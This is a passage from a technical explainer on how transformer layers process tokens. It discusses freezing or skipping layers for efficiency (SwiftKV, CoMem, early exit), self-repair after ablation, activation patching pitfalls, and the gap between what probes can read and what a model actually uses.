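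The saving largely disappears if the same examples precede every request. Software that serves many requests can process the shared examples once and keep their keys and values. If $N$ requests use the same examples, the total work is $k + N$ pairs instead of $N(k+1)$, and dropping the examples early saves only

$$\frac{n-r}{n} \times \frac{k}{k+N}$$

of it. That is 47% for one request, 19% for ten and under 3% for a hundred. What remains is a saving in memory, because the software no longer has to keep the examples' keys and values for 18 of the 32 layers. New tokens also have fewer positions to compare themselves with in those layers.

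### Why freezing saves less than dropping

Dropping a token saves all of its computation in the layers above. Freezing a token saves less because later tokens can still attend to it, so each higher layer must multiply the frozen state by its own key and value matrices. The layer can skip the token's query, attention output and feed-forward computation because the frozen state no longer changes.

For a short prompt, most of the computation is multiplying states by weight matrices. The table shows the amount of this work in one layer, in units of one multiplication by a square matrix as wide as the state. The first column is for the classic transformer design. The second uses the dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B, where four query heads share each set of keys and values, and the feed-forward part has three matrices, each 3.5 times as large as the square one.

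| Part of the layer | Classic design | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 1 | 1 |
| Keys and values | 2 | 0.5 |
| Attention output | 1 | 1 |
| Feed-forward part | 8 | 10.5 |
| Total | 12 | 13 |

Freezing a token for half of the layers therefore saves half of 10/12, or 42%, of its computation in the classic design. In Llama 3.1 8B, computing keys and values takes only about 4% of the computation, so freezing saves 48%, nearly as much as dropping the token. The same calculation applies to frozen image positions in models that take images as input.

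In their questions about capital cities, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz could freeze the earlier words from about layer 15 of 32. In the classic transformer design, this would save 17/32 × 10/12, or 44%, of the matrix computation for those words. Running the experiment doesn't itself save that much, because ordinary software computes every layer and then overwrites the result.

### Stopping early for easy words

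Freezing also solves a problem in early-exit models, which can make each prediction from a different intermediate layer. If a token exits at layer 4, it has no states in the layers above, but a later token that goes deeper still needs the earlier token's keys and values in those layers. *Accelerating Large Language Model Inference via Early-Exiting Algorithms* (2025) describes the usual solution, called state copying. The software freezes the token at its exit state and uses that state to compute approximate keys and values for all the higher layers.

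*Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (2022) tested state copying in an eight-layer version of T5, an early language model, on summaries of news articles. To isolate the effect of copying, the experiment controlled for whether the early predictions were correct. Copying did little harm, and computation could fall by a factor of up to 5.2, equivalent to running about one and a half of the eight layers per token if every layer takes the same amount of computation. This is roughly an upper limit, and reaching it requires a good measure of confidence to determine when the model can safely stop. Later work on early exits cites the result only as evidence about small T5 models.

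Copying a state unchanged also assumes that a higher layer can use it in that form. In *Jump to Conclusions*, Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023) instead multiplied the state by a matrix fitted to predict the later state from the earlier one. At 95% accuracy, this saved a further 7.9% of the layers in GPT-2, compared with copying, and a further 5.4% in BERT, an early model that fills in masked words. These are percentages of layers, not of running time. The method left the models unchanged, and fitting each matrix took only 9,000 sentences. Some of the harm from stopping early therefore comes from the form of the state, which a linear correction can partly repair.

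### Skipping the upper layers for the whole prompt

*SwiftKV* (Qiao, Yao and colleagues, 2024) applies this kind of freezing to the prompts of modern models. Every prompt token except the final one stops at a chosen layer, and the model uses its state there to compute its keys and values for every layer above. The final prompt token and all the generated tokens still pass through every layer.

Their operation count for Llama 3.1 70B agrees with the sum above. Skipping half the layers reduces the work per prompt token from 302 to 154 billion operations, which is 51.0% of the original. Computing keys and values for all the layers takes only 2.6 billion operations. More than half of the original total is attention between tokens, so the count must assume a very long prompt.

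Halving the computation would at best double the speed. Qiao and colleagues measured how many input and output tokens in total the system handled per second when every request generated 256 tokens.

| Model | Prompts of 2,000 tokens | Prompts of 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.2–1.3 times as fast | 1.8–1.9 times as fast |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.4–1.5 times as fast | 1.8–2.0 times as fast |

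The gain is smaller for short prompts because the generated tokens, which skip nothing, take up more of the total time.

The loss in accuracy depended strongly on the model. Skipping half the layers of Llama 3.1 8B lowered its average score on seven benchmarks only from 73.7 to 72.7, although its score on school math problems fell by three points. Skipping 62.5% of the layers lowered the average by about seven points. Qwen2.5 14B lost 7.4 points with only half its layers skipped. Qiao and colleagues suggest this is because states in the third quarter of its layers resemble one another less than in the other models.

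All of these results required retraining the query, key and value matrices of the skipped layers to reproduce the original model's output, a method called distillation. For the 8B model, this took three hours on eight graphics processors.

The SwiftKV paper also tests FFN-SkipLLM, an existing method that skips only feed-forward parts and needs no retraining. On Mistral Small, skipping 34–37% of these parts lowered the average score from 78.2 to 45.7. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of retraining, because FFN-SkipLLM also skips feed-forward parts for generated tokens, while SwiftKV runs every layer for those tokens.

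### Storing documents at a middle layer

A system can also skip the lower layers for text that has already been run through them. When many people ask questions about the same manual, for example, an ordinary system processes the relevant passages from the first layer each time. *CoMem* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) instead divides each document into 512-token pieces, runs them through the first layers of Qwen3-8B and stores the resulting states. When a question arrives, the system selects up to 12 pieces and runs only the remaining layers on them.

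The model has 36 layers, so storing the states after layer 12 leaves two thirds of the work and should make reading the passages 1.5 times as fast. In the measurements, reading was 1.40 times as fast, with the time falling from 932 to 664 milliseconds. The score on RULER, a set of artificial search and tracking tasks in long texts, fell from 99.19 to 96.07. Liu and colleagues also tried two other depths, training a separate adapter (a small set of extra weights in the upper layers) for each.

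| Layers run in advance | Expected speed-up | Measured speed-up | RULER score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.20 | 1.17 | 98.29 |
| 12 | 1.50 | 1.40 | 96.07 |
| 18 | 2.00 | 1.81 | 55.41 |

These times cover only reading the selected passages and the question. Writing the answer took about another 2.8 seconds in both systems, and the overall speed-up was only 1.07 to 1.09 times.

*CoMem* also reports a reduction from 50.6 to 1.3 seconds, but little of it comes from skipping layers. The slower system read all 128,000 tokens of a text, while the faster one read only selected passages, at most about 6,700 tokens including the question. The faster time also excludes processing the document in advance. In a separate comparison that includes this preparation, *CoMem* was 2.7 times as fast as ordinary processing at 128,000 tokens but slower at 8,000 and 16,000.

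The preparation is worthwhile only if the stored states are used repeatedly. For documents of 32,000 tokens and answers of up to 128 tokens, Liu and colleagues estimate that it takes about 9 to 11 questions to make up for the preparation when the states are in ordinary computer memory. Each token's state takes up 8 KiB (8,192 bytes), compared with a few bytes for its text.

Skipping layers may not be the best use of the available time. Liu and colleagues compared using stored states with running every layer on the original text, giving each method roughly equal time. That was enough for up to 12 passages with stored states and up to 10 with the original text. With the same search method, the original text scored 11.6 points higher. With a different search method for the original text, its lead shrank to one point, well within the margin of error.

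Most of the accuracy loss seems to come from preparing each piece separately, so that its states contain no information from the text before it. In one search task, including the preceding 32 tokens when preparing each piece raised the score from 92.5 to 98.5 without making the stored states larger.

*CoMem* also reports that the score returned to exactly 99.19 when the first 12 layers were computed on all the selected passages and the question together. The scores had to match, because running 12 layers on the whole input and then the other 24 is an ordinary run of the model. Replacing every state in a layer must reproduce the source run for the same reason. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it looks for the paper's claim that the upper 24 layers can work correctly if they receive compatible states.

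### Reusing outputs for similar inputs

Some systems go further and reuse activations even when the input has changed. *LLMCache* (Bansal, 2025) describes a system that looks for an earlier input with a similar meaning and reuses its stored activations at a chosen layer. On BERT and GPT-2, it ran up to 3.1 times as fast, and accuracy fell by less than 0.5%.

How much this saves depends on how often a similar enough input has occurred before. Reusing states can also produce wrong answers. As with patching, if the system replaces the state at every position, the model must give the answer to the earlier input. This is fine for two wordings of the same question, but the Merkel and Gates prompts are also similar, and reusing the Merkel states would give "German" for Gates. High accuracy may therefore show only that the matched inputs had the same answer, regardless of what the skipped layers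 compute.

Image-generating diffusion models build a picture over many steps, running the same network each time to remove a little more noise. The picture changes only slightly between neighbouring steps, so a block of layers may add nearly the same update twice in a row. Block caching reuses the earlier update instead of running the block again. Running a block only at every second step would halve its computation, but the reused update was computed from a noisier version of the picture, so small errors can accumulate. If the images are still good, this shows that the block's output changes slowly from step to step, though the model may still need the block.

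### Sharing keys and values, or sharing states

A system that reuses earlier computation can store each token's keys and values from every layer, or a single hidden state. In Qwen3-8B, the keys and values of all 36 layers take 144 KiB per token, 18 times as much as one hidden state. But later tokens can attend to stored keys and values immediately, while a stored hidden state still has to pass through the layers above it.

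In *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation*, Deng, Liu and Zhu (2026) compared passing keys and values with passing states between two copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B. One copy reads a passage containing the answer to a question. The other reads the same passage with the answer blanked out, and receives one or the other from the first copy. Without input from the first copy, the second answers about one question in five.

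Giving the second copy the first copy's keys and values in addition to its own raised its accuracy to 55.5% without any training. Training a small adapter raised this to 69.5%, which is statistically indistinguishable from the 66.5% the model scores when given the full passage. Replacing keys and values in a single layer transferred almost no information.

Replacing states did work without training. When Deng and colleagues overwrote the states at the blank with the first copy's states after layer 12, accuracy rose from 20% to 56.7%, compared with 74.2% (89 of 120 questions) for reading the full passage. They describe the two results as indistinguishable because replacing the states also scores 74.2%, but that score covers only the 89 questions that reading the full passage gets right. On those questions, reading the full passage would score 100% by definition.

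The researchers attribute the difference between states and keys to the softmax, where even a small error in a key can shift attention to another token. Replacing one layer's keys and values also does little for the simpler reason that it changes only what later tokens read in that layer. Replacing the state changes what they read in every layer above, because those layers compute their keys and values from it. Consistent with this, replacing values had some effect when the researchers did it in every layer from a chosen point upward.

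The study doesn't measure any saving in time or memory. The researchers also specified where to insert the states and chose the layer by trying several, but a working system would have to make both choices automatically. Neither method worked between models from different families.

### Why retraining weakens the evidence about depth

A speed-up that requires retraining is weak evidence about where the original model computed anything. Suppose engineers freeze "Merkel" at the embedding and train the upper layers until the model answers "German" again. This could well work, because the embeddings identify the name and the upper layers can learn to recall the language from them. The result wouldn't show that the original model had finished processing the name at the embedding.

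*SwiftKV* supports a somewhat stronger conclusion. Qiao and colleagues left the lower layers unchanged, so the prompt's states in the middle of the original model must have contained enough information for the retrained matrices to use. But the original matrices may not have been able to use this information in that form. The generated tokens also still pass through every layer, so they may do some of the processing that the prompt tokens skip.

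Accuracy after retraining also depends on how the model is retrained. Qiao and colleagues made three versions of Llama 3.1 8B that skipped the same half of the model and differed only in the training method.

| Training of the upper half | Average score |
|---|---|
| None, with no layers skipped | 73.7 |
| Query, key and value matrices, by distillation | 72.7 |
| Ordinary next-token training instead of distillation | 70.1 |
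| All weights in the upper half, by distillation | 68.2 |

The loss ranges from 1.0 to 5.5 points, although the prompt's states at the middle layer are the same in all three versions. Depending on which version they saw, a reader might conclude that the upper layers do important computation on the prompt or that they don't. A failure after retraining is therefore also hard to interpret, because better training might have fixed it.

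Even if some layers in a finished model are redundant, a model trained to skip layers also won't necessarily be more efficient. In *Learning to Skip the Middle Layers of Transformers*, Lawson and Aitchison (2025) trained 12-layer models from scratch that could skip a different number of middle layers for each token. For the same estimated amount of computation, these models predicted text no better than ordinary models with fewer layers, in a comparison that covered ordinary models of 2 to 12 layers. The estimate counted every skipped operation as computation saved, but the models actually used about as much computation as they would have without skipping.

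## When does a correct answer after replacement fail to show where information is computed?

If researchers test a model without retraining it, retraining can't explain a correct answer, but the answer can still be misleading. Later layers receive different states and compute different updates, which sometimes make up for what the replacement removed. A layer that contributes to the answer in every ordinary run can then look unnecessary.

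### When later layers compensate

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured this self-repair in a 32-layer Chinchilla language model with seven billion parameters. On 1,209 factual prompts from CounterFact, they replaced one layer's attention or feed-forward output at the last position with the corresponding output from other prompts.

They compared two effects on the logit of the model's top answer. The direct effect is what the output itself adds to that logit. The total effect is how far the logit falls when they overwrite the output and let later layers respond. Suppose an attention output adds 2 to the logit of "German". Removing it would lower the logit by 2 if later layers didn't respond, and by more if they also depended on it. If the logit falls by only 0.6, later layers must have made up the other 1.4.

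McGrath and colleagues found such compensation in most layers. For example, when they overwrote the attention output of layer 18, the attention part of layer 20 contributed much more than before. They named this the hydra effect. Some late feed-forward parts, which normally lower the score of the leading word, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score.

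At layer 23, the size of the loss explained 92% of the variation in the response. But nearly all of that response came from feed-forward parts that suppressed the answer less, so it isn't good evidence that another layer took over the missing computation. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, can't be why the model still works when parts are missing, because the model was trained without it.

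Replacing the output of a single attention head produces the same behaviour less regularly. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) replaced the outputs of individual heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models on ordinary text. Repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from word to word, and the right word's score sometimes rose after the replacement.

They estimated that possibly 30% of the repair came from a rescaling step that involves no later layer at all. Before a model converts its final state into logits, it divides the state by a number $S$ that grows with the state's length. Removing a head's output usually shortens the state, so this number falls to $S'$ and everything that remains becomes larger. If $\Delta D$ is the change in the head's direct effect, then

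$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta D$$

If the logit is 10, the head contributed 0.5 and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02, the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. The drop is more than a third smaller, even though no other part of the model has changed its output.

Freezing a position removes all later layers' updates there, so those layers cannot compensate at that position, but they can still compensate at others. Suppose layers 4 to 9 normally add "German" to the state at "Merkel", but after a freeze at layer 3, layer 22 recalls the language at "is" instead. The sufficient layer would be 3, even though layers 4 to 9 did the recall in the ordinary run. Researchers can check for this by comparing the updates at "is" in the two runs. If layer 22 adds much more to the score of "German" after the freeze, it is compensating. Researchers can also hold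 the later updates at their ordinary values to measure how much the answer would change if no later layer responded to the freeze.

Self-repair also occurs in models that make predictions from tables of data. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) skipped, repeated or swapped layers in these models. Performance often dropped just after the change and recovered in later layers. The exception was TabPFN(2.5), which typically didn't recover from changes to its early layers.

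### Backups and counterweights

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) that apparent repair often involves no backup. A later component may already counteract an earlier one in the ordinary run, and it stops doing so when the earlier one is removed. They call the later component a counterweight.

Suppose a component adds 3 to the right answer's score and a counterweight responds by subtracting 1. Removing the component also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by 2. If there is instead no counterweight, but a backup adds 1 when the component is missing, the score also falls by 2, so a single removal can't distinguish the two cases. The drop accurately measures the component's net contribution to the ordinary run in the first case, but understates its contribution of 3 in the second.

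Ahmad and colleagues therefore changed the earlier signal gradually. A backup might respond only once enough of the signal is gone, whereas a counterweight should respond in proportion to the change. They asked four models with seven to nine billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, they found one or two neurons that carried just over half of the model's preference for the right verdict. They moved these neurons' activations in steps towards their values for the opposite kind of statement, and measured the response of 81 later components. The response was nearly linear for 68 of them, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 reinforced the signal.

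The lines also predicted the response at intermediate steps that the researchers hadn't used to fit them, which is good evidence against a sudden switch. But the study covers one task with one-word answers, and the researchers selected components whose outputs promote or suppress words about truth, so the share of counterweights they found may not apply to other components. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response they checked, far below the roughly 30% for single heads on ordinary text.

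Whole layers can also oppose each other. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared the updates of neighbouring layers on about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen2, the average cosine similarity was about −0.2, where −1 means opposite directions and 0 means unrelated ones. This opposition was strongest in the first two thirds of the layers and developed during training. The second layer's correction depended on the strength of the first layer's update.

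If layer 10 adds 10 units in some direction and layer 11 removes 4 of them in response, skipping layer 10 lowers the final sum by only 6 units. Skipping each layer alone and then both together would show how much this correction reduces the effect of skipping layer 10. Such correction can't explain every case of robustness, though. Lad and colleagues found that GPT-2 models tolerate the loss of a middle layer, but Patrawala and colleagues found no such correction in GPT-2.

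### Recovery from a damaged prompt

A model may also give the right answer when the prompt is damaged. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, trained two small transformers, with 4 and 10 layers and no feed-forward parts, to continue number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8. The training sequences were all intact. The researchers then replaced 10% to 90% of the numbers with zeros or other wrong values, always leaving the last number intact. With 40% of the numbers damaged, the larger model still got half the answers right. After further training on sequences with half their numbers damaged, it reached the same accuracy with 90% damaged.

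Garg and Beck traced the recovery by patching states from the intact sequence into the run on the damaged one. Early in the 10-layer model, patching a damaged position changed the right answer's logit about 20 times as much as patching an undamaged one. By layers 3 to 4, counting from zero, patching undamaged positions had the larger effect. Near the top, almost all the effect came from patching the last position. Five language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters showed a similar shift on damaged questions.

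Part of this pattern would occur even if the model repaired nothing. The embeddings at undamaged positions are the same in both runs, so patching them before the first layer has no effect. After the last layer, only the last position can affect the prediction. The informative finding is therefore where the shift occurs. "Restoration" may also be too strong a word for the number sequences. In an evenly spaced sequence, two intact neighbours determine the next number, so the model might ignore the damaged numbers instead of reconstructing them.

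The researchers also made some or all of the eight heads in a single layer attend equally to every available position. Accuracy averaged over the layers stayed close to normal, but this average could hide a layer whose heads matter. A head with equal weights also still passes on the mean of its inputs.

This kind of recovery affects how we should interpret replacement tests that use noise. If the model still answers correctly with noise inserted at one word after layer 16, it may have finished using that word by then, or other words may supply the same information. Inserting the noise from the first layer upward distinguishes these explanations. If the model still answers correctly, the layer 16 result doesn't show at what depth the model finished using the word. The noise tests on capital cities pass this check, because accuracy was near chance when the noise began in the lowest layers.

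The prompts that survive are also not a random sample. Garg and Beck could predict whether a language model would fail from the damaged prompt's state after the first layer. Given a random failure and a random success, their predictor gave the failure the higher risk score 78% of the time on average. An experiment that analyses only surviving prompts may therefore describe an unusually robust subset.

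### States the model wouldn't normally produce

An answer can also change just because the inserted state is unusual, as with the noise in Zhang and Nanda's tests. Ahmad and colleagues place the common replacement values on one scale, which shows how unusual each one is. For a neuron with activation $a$ on the test prompt and $a'$ on its counterfactual, replacing its activation with $v$ gives a dose of

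$$\lambda = \frac{2(v - m)}{a - a'}, \qquad m = \frac{a + a'}{2}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the two prompts, and −1 reverses it. The table shows two invented pairs of activations, with an average of 4.5 over a larger set of prompts.

| Inserted value | Dose if the activations are 5 and 3 | Dose if they are 4.1 and 3.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual value | −1 | −1 |
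| Average, 4.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Zero | −4 | −40 |

Replacing the output with the average leaves half of the signal in the first pair and makes it five times as strong in the second. Replacing it with zero pushes both neurons far beyond any value that either prompt produces. Only the counterfactual gives both pairs the same dose. An output from an unrelated prompt could give any dose. Random noise changes many directions at once, so its dose along one of them doesn't describe the whole disturbance. Counterfactuals are therefore the safest of these choices, though they can still create a combination of states that never occurs in an ordinary run.

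An unusually large change to a state is a warning sign that a correct answer may not show where information is computed. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) studied vectors that researchers add to a state to make a model perform a task, such as translating into Spanish. The added vectors were 77 times as long as the typical natural difference between the relevant states in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. Vectors of natural size had little effect. Inserting the real state from a successful run at only the same layer had less than 2% of the effect of inserting the real states at that layer and every layer above it.

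The choice of comparison and blocks makes the 2% figure less surprising. The comparison run also receives the real final state, so it must reproduce the successful run. The single replacements were at blocks 7 and 8. Sia and colleagues found that other Llama models still needed access to the examples for several layers after that, so the real state at block 8 may not have contained the whole task yet. Shih and colleagues also selected cases where steering worked well, so the results don't show how common such large vectors are.

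Inserting a state gradually can show whether the model responds differently as the change grows. Garg and Beck moved the last position's state in steps from its intact value to its damaged one. Over the first quarter of the distance, a straight-line prediction of the right answer's logit worked well. At the full distance, the prediction error was about eight times as large for failed answers as for recovered ones. Failed answers could involve larger changes, but the gap between the groups also widened with each step, which a difference in size alone wouldn't explain.

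### Activating an unused route

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) explains how replacing only part of a state can change the answer through a route that the model doesn't normally use. Suppose a state has two numbers, and later layers use only the second. The first number is 1 for Merkel and −1 for Gates, while the second is 0 for both. Replacing either number alone with its Gates value has no effect, because later layers don't use the first number, and the second is the same in both runs.

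Now suppose a researcher replaces the part of the Merkel state along the diagonal direction $d = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The difference between the two states is $(-2, 0)$, and its part along $d$ is

$$d\,\big(d \cdot (-2, 0)\big) = (-1, -1)$$

Adding this to the Merkel state $(1, 0)$ gives $(0, -1)$. The second number, which was 0 for both names, is now −1, and later layers use that number. The patch therefore has an effect even though the model does not use the original difference between the names. Replacing the whole state would have given $(-1, 0)$ and had no effect.

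This can happen in real models too. Tanyel and Ayvaz discuss a direction in GPT-2 small that reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, while replacing the whole feed-forward output scored −8% on the same scale. They also report Wu and colleagues' argument, made in a reply, that such effects can still be meaningful. A larger effect from a part than from the whole doesn't prove that the part is misleading, since a direction described as genuine in the original paper also had a larger effect than the whole. A patch can also mislead when the change it makes is small. The patch in the example has a length of about 1.4, shorter than the natural difference of 2.

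The disagreement is partly about which claim the patch should support. A patch can show that changing a direction controls the answer without showing that the model normally uses that direction. To show that the model does use it, researchers should also replace the whole state and check that its ordinary variation affects the answer.

### Readable information that the model doesn't use

Researchers often try to find how deep in a model a computation happens by fitting a probe, a simple formula or classifier that predicts a quantity from the model's states. A successful probe shows that the state contains the quantity in a readable form, but later layers may not use it.

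Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, tested this difference on a task with known steps. A transformer received a number $N$, a base $B$ and a digit position $D$, and had to output

$$\left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B$$

For example, 123 in base 5 is 443, because $123 = 4 \times 25 + 4 \times 5 + 3$. The ones digit has position 0, so $D = 1$ refers to the middle digit. Dividing 123 by 5 and rounding down gives 24, and dividing 24 by 5 leaves a remainder of 4, which is the middle digit.

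Three trained copies of a ten-layer model got 99.83% of answers right on average on new combinations of numbers and bases. The prompt gives $D$ after $N$ and $B$, so the state at the position of $D$ can combine all three. Probes could read $B^D$ almost perfectly from that state at layer 0, the first layer. The quotient was most readable at layer 2, where the probe explained 96% of its variation. The answer was most readable at layer 9 in the output positions. These results suggest that the model computes the quotient at the position of $D$ and then passes it to the output.

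To test this, Darade and Thorat stopped the output positions from attending to the position of $D$ in some layers.

| Layers with this attention cut | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 99.83% |
| 4–9 | 99.75% |
| 2–9 | 91.04% |
| 1–9 | 35.06% |
| 0–9 | 32.06% |
| 0–1 | 73.08% |

Cutting layers 4 to 9 did almost no damage, even though training had improved the quotient's readability most at layer 6. Performance dropped sharply when the cut also included layer 1, which reads the state after layer 0. The output therefore depends mainly on early communication, although the 91% figure shows that later reading also contributes.

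Timing alone can't show what the output reads, because the quotient is already fairly readable in early layers. The researchers therefore gave the output positions the keys and values of $D$ from another prompt, in every layer. All the answers stayed the same when the other prompt had a different $N$ or a different $B$, but 99.84% changed to the other prompt's answers when it had a different $D$. The quotient depends on $N$ and $B$, so changing them should have changed the answers if the output read the quotient from this position. The output seems to read only the requested digit position there.

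The probes may have succeeded partly because a transformer mixes its inputs even without training. Some of the quantities were nearly as readable in untrained networks as in trained ones. Darade and Thorat don't claim that the model never computes the quotient, since it could do so at the output positions, which they didn't analyse in detail. The result comes from small models trained only for this task, but it is still strong evidence that later positions don't necessarily use a quantity that probes can read.

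A stricter test of use changes a quantity inside the model and checks whether the next step reflects the change. Shih and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model to apply a series of moves and write down the result of each. They then changed the internal representation of one intermediate result but left the written text unchanged. On two versions of the task, the next result followed from the changed value in 80% and 91% of cases, compared with about 2% for random changes of the same kind. When the next move was different, the result changed accordingly. The model must therefore have used the changed value in a further calculation.

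### Short answers and easy tasks

Which layers seem unnecessary also depends on the task. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) removed one layer at a time and tested models on school math problems, programming and news summaries. Removing certain layers sharply reduced performance in math and programming, while the summaries stayed largely stable. The sensitive layers differed between model families. Some early layers mattered little in Qwen, as did some deeper ones in Llama.

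The scoring method also affects which layers appear to matter. Many benchmarks only compare the probabilities a model gives to a few options, instead of having it write an answer. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) found that the lowest layers mattered most for this kind of score, but that the middle and deep layers were essential when models had to reason or generate text. A study that uses only multiple-choice scores could therefore make the deeper layers look far less important than they are.

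Small errors add up over long answers, so these results don't show that deep layers specialise in reasoning. If a replacement makes the model choose a wrong token once in 500 times, 99.8% of answers in a one-token test will be unaffected. If errors are independent, a 300-token solution will be free of them only 55% of the time ($0.998^{300}$). One wrong symbol can break a program, whereas a different word often does no harm in a summary.

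To separate these explanations, researchers could give the model its own correct solution and apply the replacement at each token in turn. Small errors spread evenly over the text would suggest general damage, whereas errors concentrated where the model produces the result of a calculation would suggest that the calculation needs the missing layers.

Counting only the top answer can hide a model's dependence on a layer, even in a short test. *Is One Layer Enough?* found that the final layers of TabPFN(2.5) mainly determine how certain its predictions are, so removing one could leave most top answers unchanged. Easy questions can also hide dependence. When the image was discarded from layer 16 on, LLaVA-1.5 could still detect objects but could hardly read text.

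### Reading "freezing at layer 16 keeps 98% of answers"

Researchers might test a 32-layer model on 1,000 prompts like the one about Merkel's mother tongue, all of which it normally completes correctly. If they freeze only the name's state at layer 16 and the right word remains the most probable in 980 cases, the model can reach the right answer for those 980 prompts without updating the name's state above layer 16. Testing several broader claims would require another run.

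| Claim | Why the result isn't enough | Further run |
|---|---|---|
| The name needs 16 layers of processing | Freezing lower down might work as well | Freeze at every layer, starting with the embedding |
| Later words have finished reading the name | They can still read the frozen state | Insert the Gates states after layer 16 and above |
| The upper updates at the name do nothing in an ordinary run | Other positions may compensate | Compare the updates at "is" in the frozen and ordinary runs |
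| The model doesn't need its upper 16 layers | The state at "is" still passes through all of them | Skip those layers at every position |
| The same limit applies to long reasoning | The test used facts with one-word answers | Freeze the same kind of position while the model solves written problems |

A correct answer also doesn't show that the name's state contains "German" by layer 16, since the state might only identify Merkel. Researchers could test this by inserting the state after layer 16 at the name in "The birthplace of Bill Gates is". If the model answers "Hamburg", where Merkel was born, the state still identifies her well enough for later layers to look up another fact. If the model answers "German", the state probably carries that answer strongly enough to override the new question.

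The state could contain both the identity and the language, so the answer "Hamburg" wouldn't show when the model recalled the language. The researchers could return to the original prompt, freeze the name again, and also remove the feed-forward updates at "is" above layer 16. If the model still answers "German", it didn't need those updates to recall the language. If it fails, they would have to check whether the removal also damaged unrelated answers, because the model may have needed those updates for something other than recall.

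The 20 lost answers are also ambiguous, because the attention heads in later layers may be unable to use a state from that depth. Researchers could fit a conversion matrix, like the one Yom Din and colleagues used, on other names and apply it to the frozen states. If the lost answers return, the necessary information was probably there by layer 16, in a form the later layers couldn't use directly.
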